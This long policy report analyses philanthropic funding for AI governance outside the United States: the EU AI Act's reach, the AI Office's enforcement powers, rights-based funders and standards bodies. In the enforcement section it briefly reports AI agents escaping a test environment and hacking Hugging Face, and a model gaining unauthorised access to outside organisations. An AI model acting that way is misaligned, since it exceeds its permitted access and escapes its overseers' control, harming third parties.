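- customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product dearer or slightly worse;
- two versions would cost a lot to build and maintain.

The last condition explains why some rules are more likely than others to spread beyond the EU. If the EU requires a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and the company trains one model for the whole world, then the model that Americans use has been tested too. A rule that European users must see a particular warning is less likely to spread, because the company can easily turn the warning off elsewhere. It may still choose to leave it on. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest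 chance that labels on AI-generated content would spread, because removing them could come to look dishonest.

"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" predicted that the *de facto* effect, in which companies choose to follow EU rules outside the EU, would be strongest among some of the products that the draft Act classed as high-risk. The Commission estimated that high-risk products made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Medical devices and some systems for managing workers were likely candidates, while credit scoring was less likely because its markets are more regional. The paper also suggested that the makers of what the Act now calls general-purpose models might comply worldwide, so that products built on those models would meet EU requirements by default. This last claim matters most to a safety funder, but it was also one of the paper's more speculative ones, since the Commission's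 2021 proposal had no specific rules for such models.

Governments might copy the Act because they think it is good, because the EU promotes it in international bodies or trade deals, or because local companies ask them to. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how the third could happen. A Guatemalan company that exports AI products to Europe has to meet EU rules, so it has a reason to lobby for the same rules at home so that its local competitors bear the same costs.

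The Guatemalan case also raises an objection. The paper warns that compliance may require large investments in staff and technology, and that poorer countries may end up with rules designed for other economies. A funder that helps to shape EU law may therefore also be shaping Guatemalan law, without anyone in Guatemala having asked it to. Siegmann and Anderljung argued instead that if EU rules are going to spread anyway, getting them right matters more.

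### Whether the effect is real for AI

Evidence since 2022 is mixed. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) looked for signs of EU law in the privacy policies of chatbot makers. The companies still used the GDPR's vocabulary years after that law took effect, but the AI Act had left "only faint traces". Only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the Act explicitly, and it did so in a supplementary document. The paper cites a legal commentary that calls the Act's supposed spread a "Brussels Mirage".

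This is weaker evidence against the effect than it sounds, because a privacy policy would naturally cover the GDPR but not tests of dangerous abilities. The Act's duties on general-purpose models had also only begun to apply in August 2025, about three months before the paper appeared.

Two other pieces of evidence concern safety more directly. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to CFG. OpenAI also reported a 2026 security incident, which involved its models and the AI platform Hugging Face, to the Commission's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* contrasts this with doubts about whether American state laws could handle such an event, but warns that the EU's reporting duty has important limits too. Both examples show American companies dealing with European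 regulators, but they don't prove that the companies made their models safer.

Most of the argument fails if enforcement is weak, because a company has little reason to redesign a product for a rule that nobody applies. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025), a comparison of AI rules in four jurisdictions, questions whether regulators in so many member states can coordinate. That problem is less serious for the most capable models, which the Commission supervises itself. The Commission still needs enough people who understand the models, though. CFG lists hiring such people into government, at close to industry pay, among its six most urgent proposals.

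CFG warns that Europe's power to export its standards, known as the Brussels effect, will shrink if its economy keeps losing ground. According to the early-2022 list, civilian product rules would have little influence on AGI developed by an army or an intelligence agency. *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories* argues that the Brussels effect matters far more on some paths of AI development than on others. A donor who expects companies to sell gradually improving models to the public for many years should value Brussels more than one who expects a sudden leap inside a single laboratory.

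### What the first dollars would buy

Even if EU law matters a great deal, a grant for work on it is worthwhile only if the money can change something. Supporters of spreading the money argue that it can, because so few people were doing the work. According to *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, about five people from the effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of the AI safety field's staff and money, were working full-time on EU AI governance in early 2022. A sixth was likely to find something important that nobody else was doing, which was presumably harder for the hundredth researcher in Washington.

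Early funding might also have longer-lasting effects. The EU had to legally define terms such as "accuracy", "robustness" and "general purpose", and the list suggests that these definitions could shape industry practice for 15 to 30 years. Winning officials' trust takes several years, so people who arrive after the important decisions can't easily catch up.

But the count of five people covers only one movement. Consumer groups, academics, digital rights organisations and companies also worked on the AI Act, and some of them probably worked on the same issues. Michael Aird, who collected arguments for the EU's importance in *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes*, thought the EU was probably already getting enough attention from AI governance people. He also said he had written quickly and outside his area of expertise.

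Muehlhauser has blamed the funding gap in neglected countries mainly on a shortage of promising applications. Where no competent organisation exists, the first grants may achieve very little until someone spends time finding a founder. Critics can answer that creating organisations is now a large part of the funder's job. Coefficient Giving describes its grantmaking as increasingly proactive, with staff who look for founders instead of waiting for proposals, so a shortage of applicants excuses it less than it would a passive funder.

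### Other governments as a hedge

Funding AI governance work outside the United States can be a hedge against Washington refusing to regulate AI. If Washington does refuse, most of the money spent on drafting American rules may achieve little for years. Work in other capitals could then be the only work with government support, and so would be worth more than its average value suggests.

Franklin (2026) makes a version of this case for the "middle powers", a loose term for influential countries other than the US and China. He proposes that they set mandatory rules for every AI company operating in their territory, including rules that require companies to disclose safety practices and report incidents. Companies that wanted access to those markets would have to comply, even if the US and Chinese governments objected. He also argues that worsening relations between Europe and the US give European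 governments more freedom to talk to China about emergency procedures and warning signs.

CFG reached a similar position by another method. Its researchers described five possible futures, from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own improvement. They then scored more than forty policies and kept twenty that held up well in all five futures. One of the twenty was promoting the EU's code of practice as a global baseline. The results depend on which futures the researchers imagine and how they score the policies, but the method suits a funder that can't predict what Washington will do.

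Washington may punish the countries that serve as the hedge. Brookings expects that the US could respond to middle powers' joint efforts to build their own AI capacity by attaching conditions to exports of advanced chips, tightening cloud computing contracts or using security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. It also describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, warning partners against joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. Reuters couldn't establish whether the letter would be sent. These examples concern industrial policy, so they only suggest how Washington might treat foreign safety rules. If it responded to those rules in the same way, it would weaken the hedge just when a funder most needed it.

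Franklin accepts that an American government hostile to safety rules is a serious problem for his plan. He hopes that if China and the middle powers agreed on basic safeguards, American companies that favour safety would find it easier to argue that caution need not make them less competitive. A different administration after 2028 might also join an existing arrangement. He calls parts of this optimistic. Still, a hedge can be worth funding even if it is unlikely to succeed, provided it costs little compared with the main investment.

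Foreign money can cause a backlash. Opponents of an AI law could accuse its supporters of working for an American billionaire, which might hurt them even if their research was excellent. There is little evidence that this has happened. *Here's what I think we should do*, a set of recommendations by an American commentator, complains that the EU opened a technology office in San Francisco and advised Californian legislators. But that is an American's resentment of a foreign government, so it is weak evidence of how people elsewhere react to American donors. Coefficient Giving's own view that European policy groups benefit from European funders is more relevant. It supports a mix of donors, which could still include Coefficient Giving.

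### Leaving some arenas to other donors

A funder can believe that work is valuable and still think someone else should pay for it. Regulators are the clearest example. An enforcement office needs permanent staff, and if a private donor with opinions about AI policy paid their salaries, companies would have good grounds to question the office's independence. Taxpayers are a better source of money for regulators, and for much of the research capacity that CFG wants European governments to build.

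Local donors have an advantage when a group's influence depends on who supports it, and they are more likely to know whom officials trust. Smaller funders can make grants that a large one finds too small to be worth investigating. Rights-based funders are better suited to work on problems such as unfair welfare algorithms, which may do great harm without risking catastrophe.

Some projects may not need an international donor or forum. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* starts from the premise that cooperation between states takes effort and resources, and identifies features that make it worthwhile, including harms that cross borders, companies moving to places with weaker rules, differences in governments' capacity, and the need for systems or rules to work together. A model that helps people make weapons has several of these features, while a ministry's rules for buying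 school software may have few.

This division of labour works only if the other donors exist and know what to fund. Brussels and Geneva may have such donors, but which of them actually gave money has to be checked for each place. Many new donors also depend on the same few advisers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance, most of it held up until a tiny number of people can find and check projects. If those advisers know Washington best, new donors may leave the same gap outside the United States.

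Public money also arrives slowly, and governments seldom pay for organisations that criticise them. A small grant can sometimes show a ministry that a job is worth doing before the ministry takes over the cost. A funder that declines to make such grants may delay the public money it is counting on.

### The rules of the 2026 call for proposals

The best evidence of how Coefficient Giving applied some of these ideas is its open call for AI governance projects, which closed on 25 January 2026. The call was open to every country and listed international governance among its subjects, so it does not support the theory that the funder had a rule against work abroad. Its other conditions could still have had uneven effects.

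Coefficient Giving's main condition for funding governance work was that it be likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI, such as the deliberate misuse of advanced systems or a loss of control over them. In the first round it looked mainly at whether the project had a plausible way of reducing those risks, and whether the applicant had a good record and showed sound strategic judgement. It held requests for general support to a higher standard than requests for a specific project, and preferred researchers who worked with an established institution.

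The funder preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. It generally discouraged proposals for new organisations with several broad aims, but would consider a new organisation built around one focused project. Groups that are not charities under US law faced extra checks, and applicants in some countries might also face local rules on foreign funding that could delay a grant.

Two invented applicants show how these conditions might work. A new group in Nairobi wants $120,000 a year to advise African ministries on AI in hospitals, schools and policing. The group has no track record, its aims are broad, its budget is below the preferred minimum, and most of its work has little to do with catastrophic risk. Its application would probably fail at the first stage. An established institute in the same city wants $300,000 a year to study how African governments could help verify an international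 agreement on dangerous models. Its application would face the extra legal checks but otherwise fits the call well.

Each condition is defensible. Larger grants save staff time, a good record reduces the risk of waste, and a funder concerned with catastrophe can reasonably ask for work on it. Together, the conditions appear to favour places that already have mature organisations working on catastrophic risk, and most of those organisations are American or British. Without figures on applications and success rates by country, outsiders can't tell whether the conditions kept good projects out or whether few good projects applied.

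Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (July 2026) announced that Watney would take over US AI policy and that Muehlhauser's team would become "AI Governance & International Policy". The new name could mean that experienced grantmakers will spend more time on other countries. The change could also widen the gap between American and international funding, since the American team is hiring several people who are expected to manage very large budgets. The announcement gave no budget for international work.

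### The facts in dispute

People who accept the same values and the same arithmetic could still disagree about where to spend the money, because they expect different things to happen.

People disagree about whether EU law changes the models that American companies sell elsewhere. The best test would be to compare a company's safety tests and release decisions before and after the EU AI Act's duties began, and to check whether users outside Europe received the same version. Signatures on a code and wording in a privacy policy are weak evidence by comparison.

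People in this debate also disagree about how likely the United States is to pass binding safety rules, how long that would take, and whether it would let other governments enforce theirs. A donor who thinks an American law is close should focus on its details. One who expects the United States to hold out for years should give more to work in other countries as a hedge, unless American retaliation would make that work useless.

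Coefficient Giving could help show how many good projects went without money by publishing the number of applications and grants by country, along with its main reasons for refusal. If it had rejected many strong projects in Europe or the Global South, that would suggest its standards or staffing were at fault. If it had rejected few, the argument would shift to how hard anyone had looked for founders.

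The case for leaving an area to others depends on whether another donor or a government would have paid for the same work in time to affect a decision.

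## Continental Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to investigate and fine companies that build the most capable AI models, including American companies. No national regulator has this power, so a donor who wants to reduce catastrophic risk has more reason to pay for work in Brussels than in Paris or Berlin. National governments still help write EU law, and their regulators will enforce most of the Act's other rules, so a donor concerned about AI in policing or welfare may well prefer to fund work in the national capitals.

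### Who supervises what

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act treats a model separately from an AI system, which is a finished product that may use one. National authorities supervise most systems, but the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, widened the AI Office's responsibility for them. The division now looks like this, according to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's formal name:

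| Type of AI | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office |
| Systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model | AI Office, with exceptions |
| Systems within very large online platforms or search engines | AI Office |
| Most other systems | National authorities |
| Systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |

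For example, OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model behind it, so the AI Office supervises both. If a German recruitment firm used the same model in a product that ranks job applicants, a German authority would supervise that product. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, which include AI in products with their own safety laws and systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts.

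A national authority can also ask the AI Office to act on a system that the AI Office supervises. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will.

All makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The makers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Most of these risks could also appear in a safety funder's description of its aims.

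### The Commission's powers

The duties on model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the Commission has gained since.

The European Commission can start by demanding documents from a company. If those are insufficient, or if its scientific advisers warn of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must give the evaluators access, which can include the source code. If the Commission finds a breach or a serious risk, it can tell the company to fix the problem and, in an extreme case, to restrict the model or take it off the European market. The company can avoid some of these measures by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. The detailed rules for evaluations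 and fines took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The maximum fine for the maker of a general-purpose model is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Companies that break the Act's bans on certain uses of AI can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

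The Commission itself fines model makers. Christoph contrasts this with the GDPR, where enforcement depends on authorities in 27 countries and has been slow, partly because some of them lacked resources. A donor who wants the rules on advanced models enforced can therefore concentrate on one office.

### The code of practice

The AI Act describes the duties of companies that make advanced models in broad terms. Independent experts turned these duties into more specific instructions in a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the makers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while those that don't sign must show compliance in another way.

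*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Mistral and most of the leading American developers. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Signing has some practical benefits. According to Christoph, Commission guidelines promise signatories more trust and warn other companies to expect more requests for information.

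For a donor, the code is one of the cheaper ways to influence large companies. A researcher who persuades its drafters to require a better test for dangerous abilities could change what several leading developers do, without any new law. Getting the same requirement into the Act itself might take years.

### The delays in the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they could seriously affect people's safety or rights. The rules for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed most of the rules to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

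EU legislators said they made the change mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and testing arrangements that the rules depend on. The delay therefore mostly affects the part of the Act that national authorities enforce. The Omnibus did not change the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

It also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and national authorities and the AI Office share responsibility for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

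### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, within four weeks of gaining its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks.

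This was a change of approach. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler wrote that supervision had been "very cooperative" until then. His firm represents model providers, so he had seen it from the companies' side.

Two incidents that summer made the questions about security more urgent. OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. According to a Euronews report, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) summarised the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but could not verify it.

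Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, later confirmed much of this to Portuguese journalists, saying that all the companies had answered the August requests. On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which occurred in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations were possible.

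The only steps against model makers that the Commission had made public by early December were requests for information. It is too early to call this a failure. The Commission opened cases against large companies within months of starting to enforce the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, but Christoph notes that none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year.

Doubt about whether the AI Act covers testing may matter more than the slow start. The Act exempts some research, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exemption covers testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question about models that escape from a test environment. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could control a model on sale in Europe but might have little power over it while its maker is still testing it. Some of the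 accidents that worry safety funders most could happen at that stage. A small team of lawyers could work on how to interpret the exemption or whether to change it, at very little cost by the standards of AI philanthropy.

Political pressure could also weaken enforcement. After the Commission announced a €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Such threats might lead the Commission to favor quiet commitments over public penalties. That wouldn't necessarily be bad for safety if the commitments were strict and someone checked compliance.

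### What a grant could change in Brussels

The AI Office is small for its job. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gave a similar count before the new powers took effect.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to those two teams, the teams would grow from 72 people to 110. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Some of the current 72 may work on other things.

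Taxpayers rather than philanthropists should pay the salaries of AI Office staff, but donors can help supply people for the jobs. This is the best argument for Coefficient Giving's spending of about $2.6 million on training through the Talos Network and Training for Good. If ten of their fellows (a hypothetical figure) joined the AI Office's compliance and safety teams, they would make up about 14% of the two teams, at a cost of roughly $260,000 each. A programme in Washington would probably have to place far more people to supply the same share of officials working on AI.

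A list of alumni in good jobs wouldn't prove that the fellowships worked. Talented applicants might have reached the Commission without help, and a fellow who joins an AI company's lobbying team could weaken the rules. A better test would compare the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and count how many in each group were working on AI policy a few years later.

Outside experts have a more direct route to the AI Office. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a separate Advisory Forum (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can alert the AI Office to serious risks, and an alert can lead to a model evaluation. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control, the difficulty of monitoring them and AI that improves itself (European Commission,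 *AI Scientific Panel*). These topics are close to safety funders' central concerns.

The panel's members include Markus Anderljung, who worked at GovAI when he co-wrote the paper on the Brussels effect. Members serve in a personal capacity, so GovAI's grants should not be counted as spending on Brussels. Still, British and American grants can produce experts whom the Commission later uses, which a count of grants by country does not show.

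Advocacy groups have been pressing the Commission to use its powers. SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, was one of the organisations behind a letter to the Commission's leaders shortly before enforcement began. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, because by her count only about 35 of its staff worked on enforcement.

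The AI Office did question those companies within a month. This is weak evidence that the letter worked, because the Hugging Face hack had given the Commission a separate strong reason to question them.

In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French AI safety centre CeSIA also wrote to the EU's national leaders. Uuk (2026) summarises their requests in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

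The Commission has accepted part of that argument. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. Research on how to run such tests would be a good use of a grant, because the Commission already wants the result and has the legal power to act on it.

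The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Even groups with no technical staff could contribute, since one lawyer could prepare a well-documented complaint or advise an employee who wants to report a danger.

Money spent in Brussels could plausibly affect the companies that build the strongest models, though no one has yet shown that it has. The useful jobs are specific and fairly cheap, so the near absence of Coefficient Giving grants for EU policy work, as opposed to training, is harder to defend now that the Commission has these powers.

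### France, Germany and smaller countries

National governments have less control over the leading AI companies than the AI Office does, but they still influence EU rules. Their ministers vote on EU laws, so the French and German governments will have a say whenever legislators reopen the AI Act. Member states also sit on the AI Board, which joined the Commission in endorsing the code of practice. An adviser whom a ministry trusts could therefore affect rules that bind OpenAI, though less directly than through the AI Office.

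France has at least two groups with a clear focus on safety, SaferAI and CeSIA. They have written to EU leaders about enforcement, which suggests that a group can work on EU policy from Paris. Germany has KIRA, a Berlin think tank on AI risks. None of the three appears in the tally of Coefficient Giving's published grants, though they may have had unpublished grants or support from other safety funders.

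The clearest example of safety funding in a smaller country is Norway, where Coefficient Giving supports Langsikt's advocacy. Grants to rights-based groups elsewhere provide a comparison. The figures for Ireland, Germany and Italy come from the European AI & Society Fund's *Grantee Database*, and the amounts per year assume even spending:

| Country | Recipient | Purpose | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
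| Norway | Langsikt | AI safety policy | $660,000 over three years | $220,000 |
| Ireland | Irish Council for Civil Liberties | Enforcement of AI rules | €200,000 over two years | €100,000 |
| Italy | The Good Lobby Italy | Coalition on digital rights and AI policy | €111,708 over two years | €56,000 |
| Germany | Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte | Legal work on AI and large technology companies | €105,000 over two years | €53,000 |

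These are single grants, so they don't show which country has the most money for AI policy. Still, Norway is an odd place for Coefficient Giving's only published grant to a national advocacy group on the continent, because it adopts many EU market rules but has no vote on them. Germany has a large vote, although it has no leading AI company of OpenAI's size. The same money would probably have done more in Berlin if the aim was to influence the companies that build the strongest models.

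Coefficient Giving could reasonably answer that it funds good organisations where it finds them. A capable group in Oslo may achieve more than a weak one in Berlin, and Norwegian diplomats can argue for safety in international talks.

When the EU adopted the Omnibus in July 2026, legislators described the national arrangements for supervising AI as delayed, without naming particular countries. Member states are responsible for choosing their supervisory authorities and giving them enough resources. Under the new dates, member states have until December 2027 to prepare for most of the high-risk rules, so local groups have about a year to influence how the authorities work.

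The Irish Council for Civil Liberties plans to use its grant to work with AI regulators and bodies that protect fundamental rights. It has also investigated how Irish public bodies buy and use AI. If an unfair system affects people's benefits or job applications, this work may help them more than anything the AI Office does about advanced models, though it would do much less to prevent a catastrophe.

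### The European AI & Society Fund

The funder that made the Irish, Italian and German grants has given more to AI policy in Europe than any other philanthropic funder this section has figures for.

The European AI & Society Fund pools money from foundations and grants it to public interest groups. It has worked with 20 funders and awarded €13.6 million across 27 countries since 2020, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. That is more than four times the $3.3 million that Coefficient Giving has published for continental Europe, even before converting euros to dollars.

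The fund has also raised €10 million from 18 partners in 18 months. Some of this money may be included in the €13.6 million going out, so adding the two figures could count it twice. The partners include the American Hewlett Foundation and AI Collaborative, part of the philanthropic network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The Dutch postcode lottery has contributed €1 million. The fund therefore only partly helps European groups avoid depending on American donors, though pooling grants keeps any one foundation from choosing the recipients alone.

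The European AI & Society Fund distributed €2.4 million in 2025. One of its calls, for projects to hold people accountable when AI causes harm, attracted a record 325 proposals and led to 15 grants, so under 5% of proposals were funded. The fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) describes "an abundance of strong work" among the applicants. A funder has an interest in saying so, and some of the proposals must have been weak. But if even one in ten was good enough to fund, the fund turned away about as many good projects as it supported.

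About three-quarters of the applicants to that call were social justice organisations rather than technology specialists. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, found too few promising applications in neglected countries. The two funders were looking for different work, so Europe may have plenty of groups that want to challenge harmful uses of AI but few that want to study how a model might escape control.

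The fund's "Build" grants support an organisation's main work over a longer period. Nine that it issued in January 2026 total about €1.14 million over two years, an average of €63,000 a year each. The largest was the Irish grant, and the smallest, €80,000, went to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, for work with EU institutions in Brussels. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, received €120,000 to monitor how member states enforce the AI Act and to bring complaints and court cases, among other work.

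Most of these sums would pay for about one employee. They are well below Coefficient Giving's preferred minimum of $200,000 a year.

It also offers smaller kinds of help. It set aside €10,000 for joint action, which supported work on biometric surveillance at Pride marches in Hungary. When the Commission proposed to simplify its technology laws, the fund paid an independent legal academic to identify the protections its grantees should defend. Grants of €5,000 paid for training and wellbeing, and 29 grantees asked for one in 2025.

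### How far rights-based work covers catastrophic risk

None of the nine grant descriptions mentions catastrophic risk, but the work the fund supports overlaps with a safety funder's aims in several ways.

Both kinds of group need the AI Act to survive attempts to weaken it and the Commission to enforce it. Seven of the nine descriptions mention the Act by name. The Ada Lovelace Institute plans to work with the AI Office, and the European branch of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which received €120,000, promotes civil society's role in enforcement. Uuk reports that the branch's deputy director became one of the two chairs of the Advisory Forum in November 2026. Rights-based funders have therefore helped support an organisation with a formal place in the system that oversees advanced models.

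The law also connects rights and safety by listing threats to fundamental rights among large-scale risks, alongside biological weapons and loss of control. If a rights group won a court ruling that a company must let outsiders examine its risk assessments, a safety group could use the same ruling. Rights groups are often better at this work because they have more experience with complaints and litigation.

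Most of the work the nine recipients plan has little connection with advanced models. It covers the environmental impact of data centres, the treatment of migrants and sex workers, consumer standards, competition and public bodies' use of AI. Someone who can show that a welfare algorithm discriminates may not know how to check whether a model can help make a pathogen. Giving the same organisations more money wouldn't create that expertise unless they hired different people.

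The two kinds of group may also compete for officials' time. In August the AI Office questioned more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, and the leading developers about safety. It has so few enforcement staff that assigning officials to examine training summaries leaves fewer to ask about containment. Touzet's advice to concentrate on the most capable models would help a safety funder, but could leave an artist or a rights group waiting longer for an answer about a smaller company.

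The overlap covers general enforcement much better than the technical work that catastrophic risk requires. Of the nine grant descriptions, only the Ada Lovelace Institute's mentions the AI Office, and that grant is worth €40,000 a year for several activities. A safety funder could reasonably rely on rights-based donors for much of the litigation and public pressure, but it would still have to pay for people who can examine the evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic send to the Commission and tell it what is missing.

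## Standards bodies

The EU postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The engineers, lawyers, consultants and campaigners who write those standards depend on employers, clients or grants to pay for their time. Funding one of them costs little compared with most AI policy work, so a small grant might achieve a lot. Coefficient Giving's published grants include only one to an organisation dedicated to AI standards.

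### How a legal phrase becomes a technical requirement

The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to identify the risks to people and reduce them to an acceptable level. It doesn't specify how to measure a risk or what level is acceptable. Since 1985 the EU has generally left such details to European standards organisations.

The process begins with a formal request from the Commission. The Commission first requested AI standards in 2023, before the Act had passed, and amended the request in 2025. It sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

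A JTC 21 working group began the risk management standard in April 2024, according to the German standards body DIN. The draft was ready for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) treats risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, and sets out a process for dealing with it.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It would first write down what the software is for and how employers might foreseeably misuse it. It would list the hazards, such as lower rankings for people who took time off to raise children, estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, and compare the result with its criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk was too high, the company would change the software, check that the change had worked and judge the risk that remained. After the sale it would keep collecting information about problems and act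 on them.

The draft requires companies to set objective criteria for what the law calls acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One company might therefore accept a 2% gap between how often its software rejects equally qualified men and women, while another accepts 5%. Both could follow the standard if they justified their choices.

National standards bodies in 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, then collect comments and vote on the draft. It passes if enough members support it and those members represent enough people. A draft that passes can skip a second vote, under emergency measures that CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025.

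The European Commission does not write the standard, but seven of its officials have registered as observers on JTC 21. In a February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that these officials explain the law and point out problems early. Commission staff also review the finished text, checking among other things whether its wording is clear and its tests are reproducible. If they are satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which triggers the presumption of compliance with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

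Many companies will probably choose to follow the standard. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance".

### The international committee

The two main worldwide standards organisations, ISO and IEC, have a joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China. SC 42's standards have no special status under the AI Act unless CEN and CENELEC adopt them and the Commission cites them.

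JTC 21 can adopt an international text instead of writing its own, which saves work but ties it to another committee's timetable. In late 2025 it was doing this with draft 24970. Adam Leon Smith noted in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that experts had already agreed on the text, yet a draft JTC 21 had written itself reached the voting stage first.

Sometimes the international text doesn't fit European law. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, could not satisfy the Act's quality management duty, because the standard and the Act had fundamentally different aims and definitions of "risk". The European risk management draft, by contrast, covers risks to people's health, safety and rights, and specifically excludes risks that organisations themselves face. For the maker of the recruitment software, an unfair rejection would matter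 because it harmed the applicant, even if it never led to a lawsuit.

A donor who pays for an expert to serve on SC 42 may influence European law, or the Commission may reject the result. Even then, the expert's work could affect companies elsewhere that choose to follow the international standard.

### Who sits on the committees

About 200 people registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). National standards bodies appoint most of the experts, and 17 other organisations take part as partners or liaisons. These organisations can comment on drafts, but the national bodies vote.

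EU law gives four organisations a special role in representing interests that might otherwise go unheard. They receive public money for their work on standards of every kind, not only those for AI:

| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | Average EU funding a year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
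| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mainly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the group on inclusiveness |

Other civil society groups take part too, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

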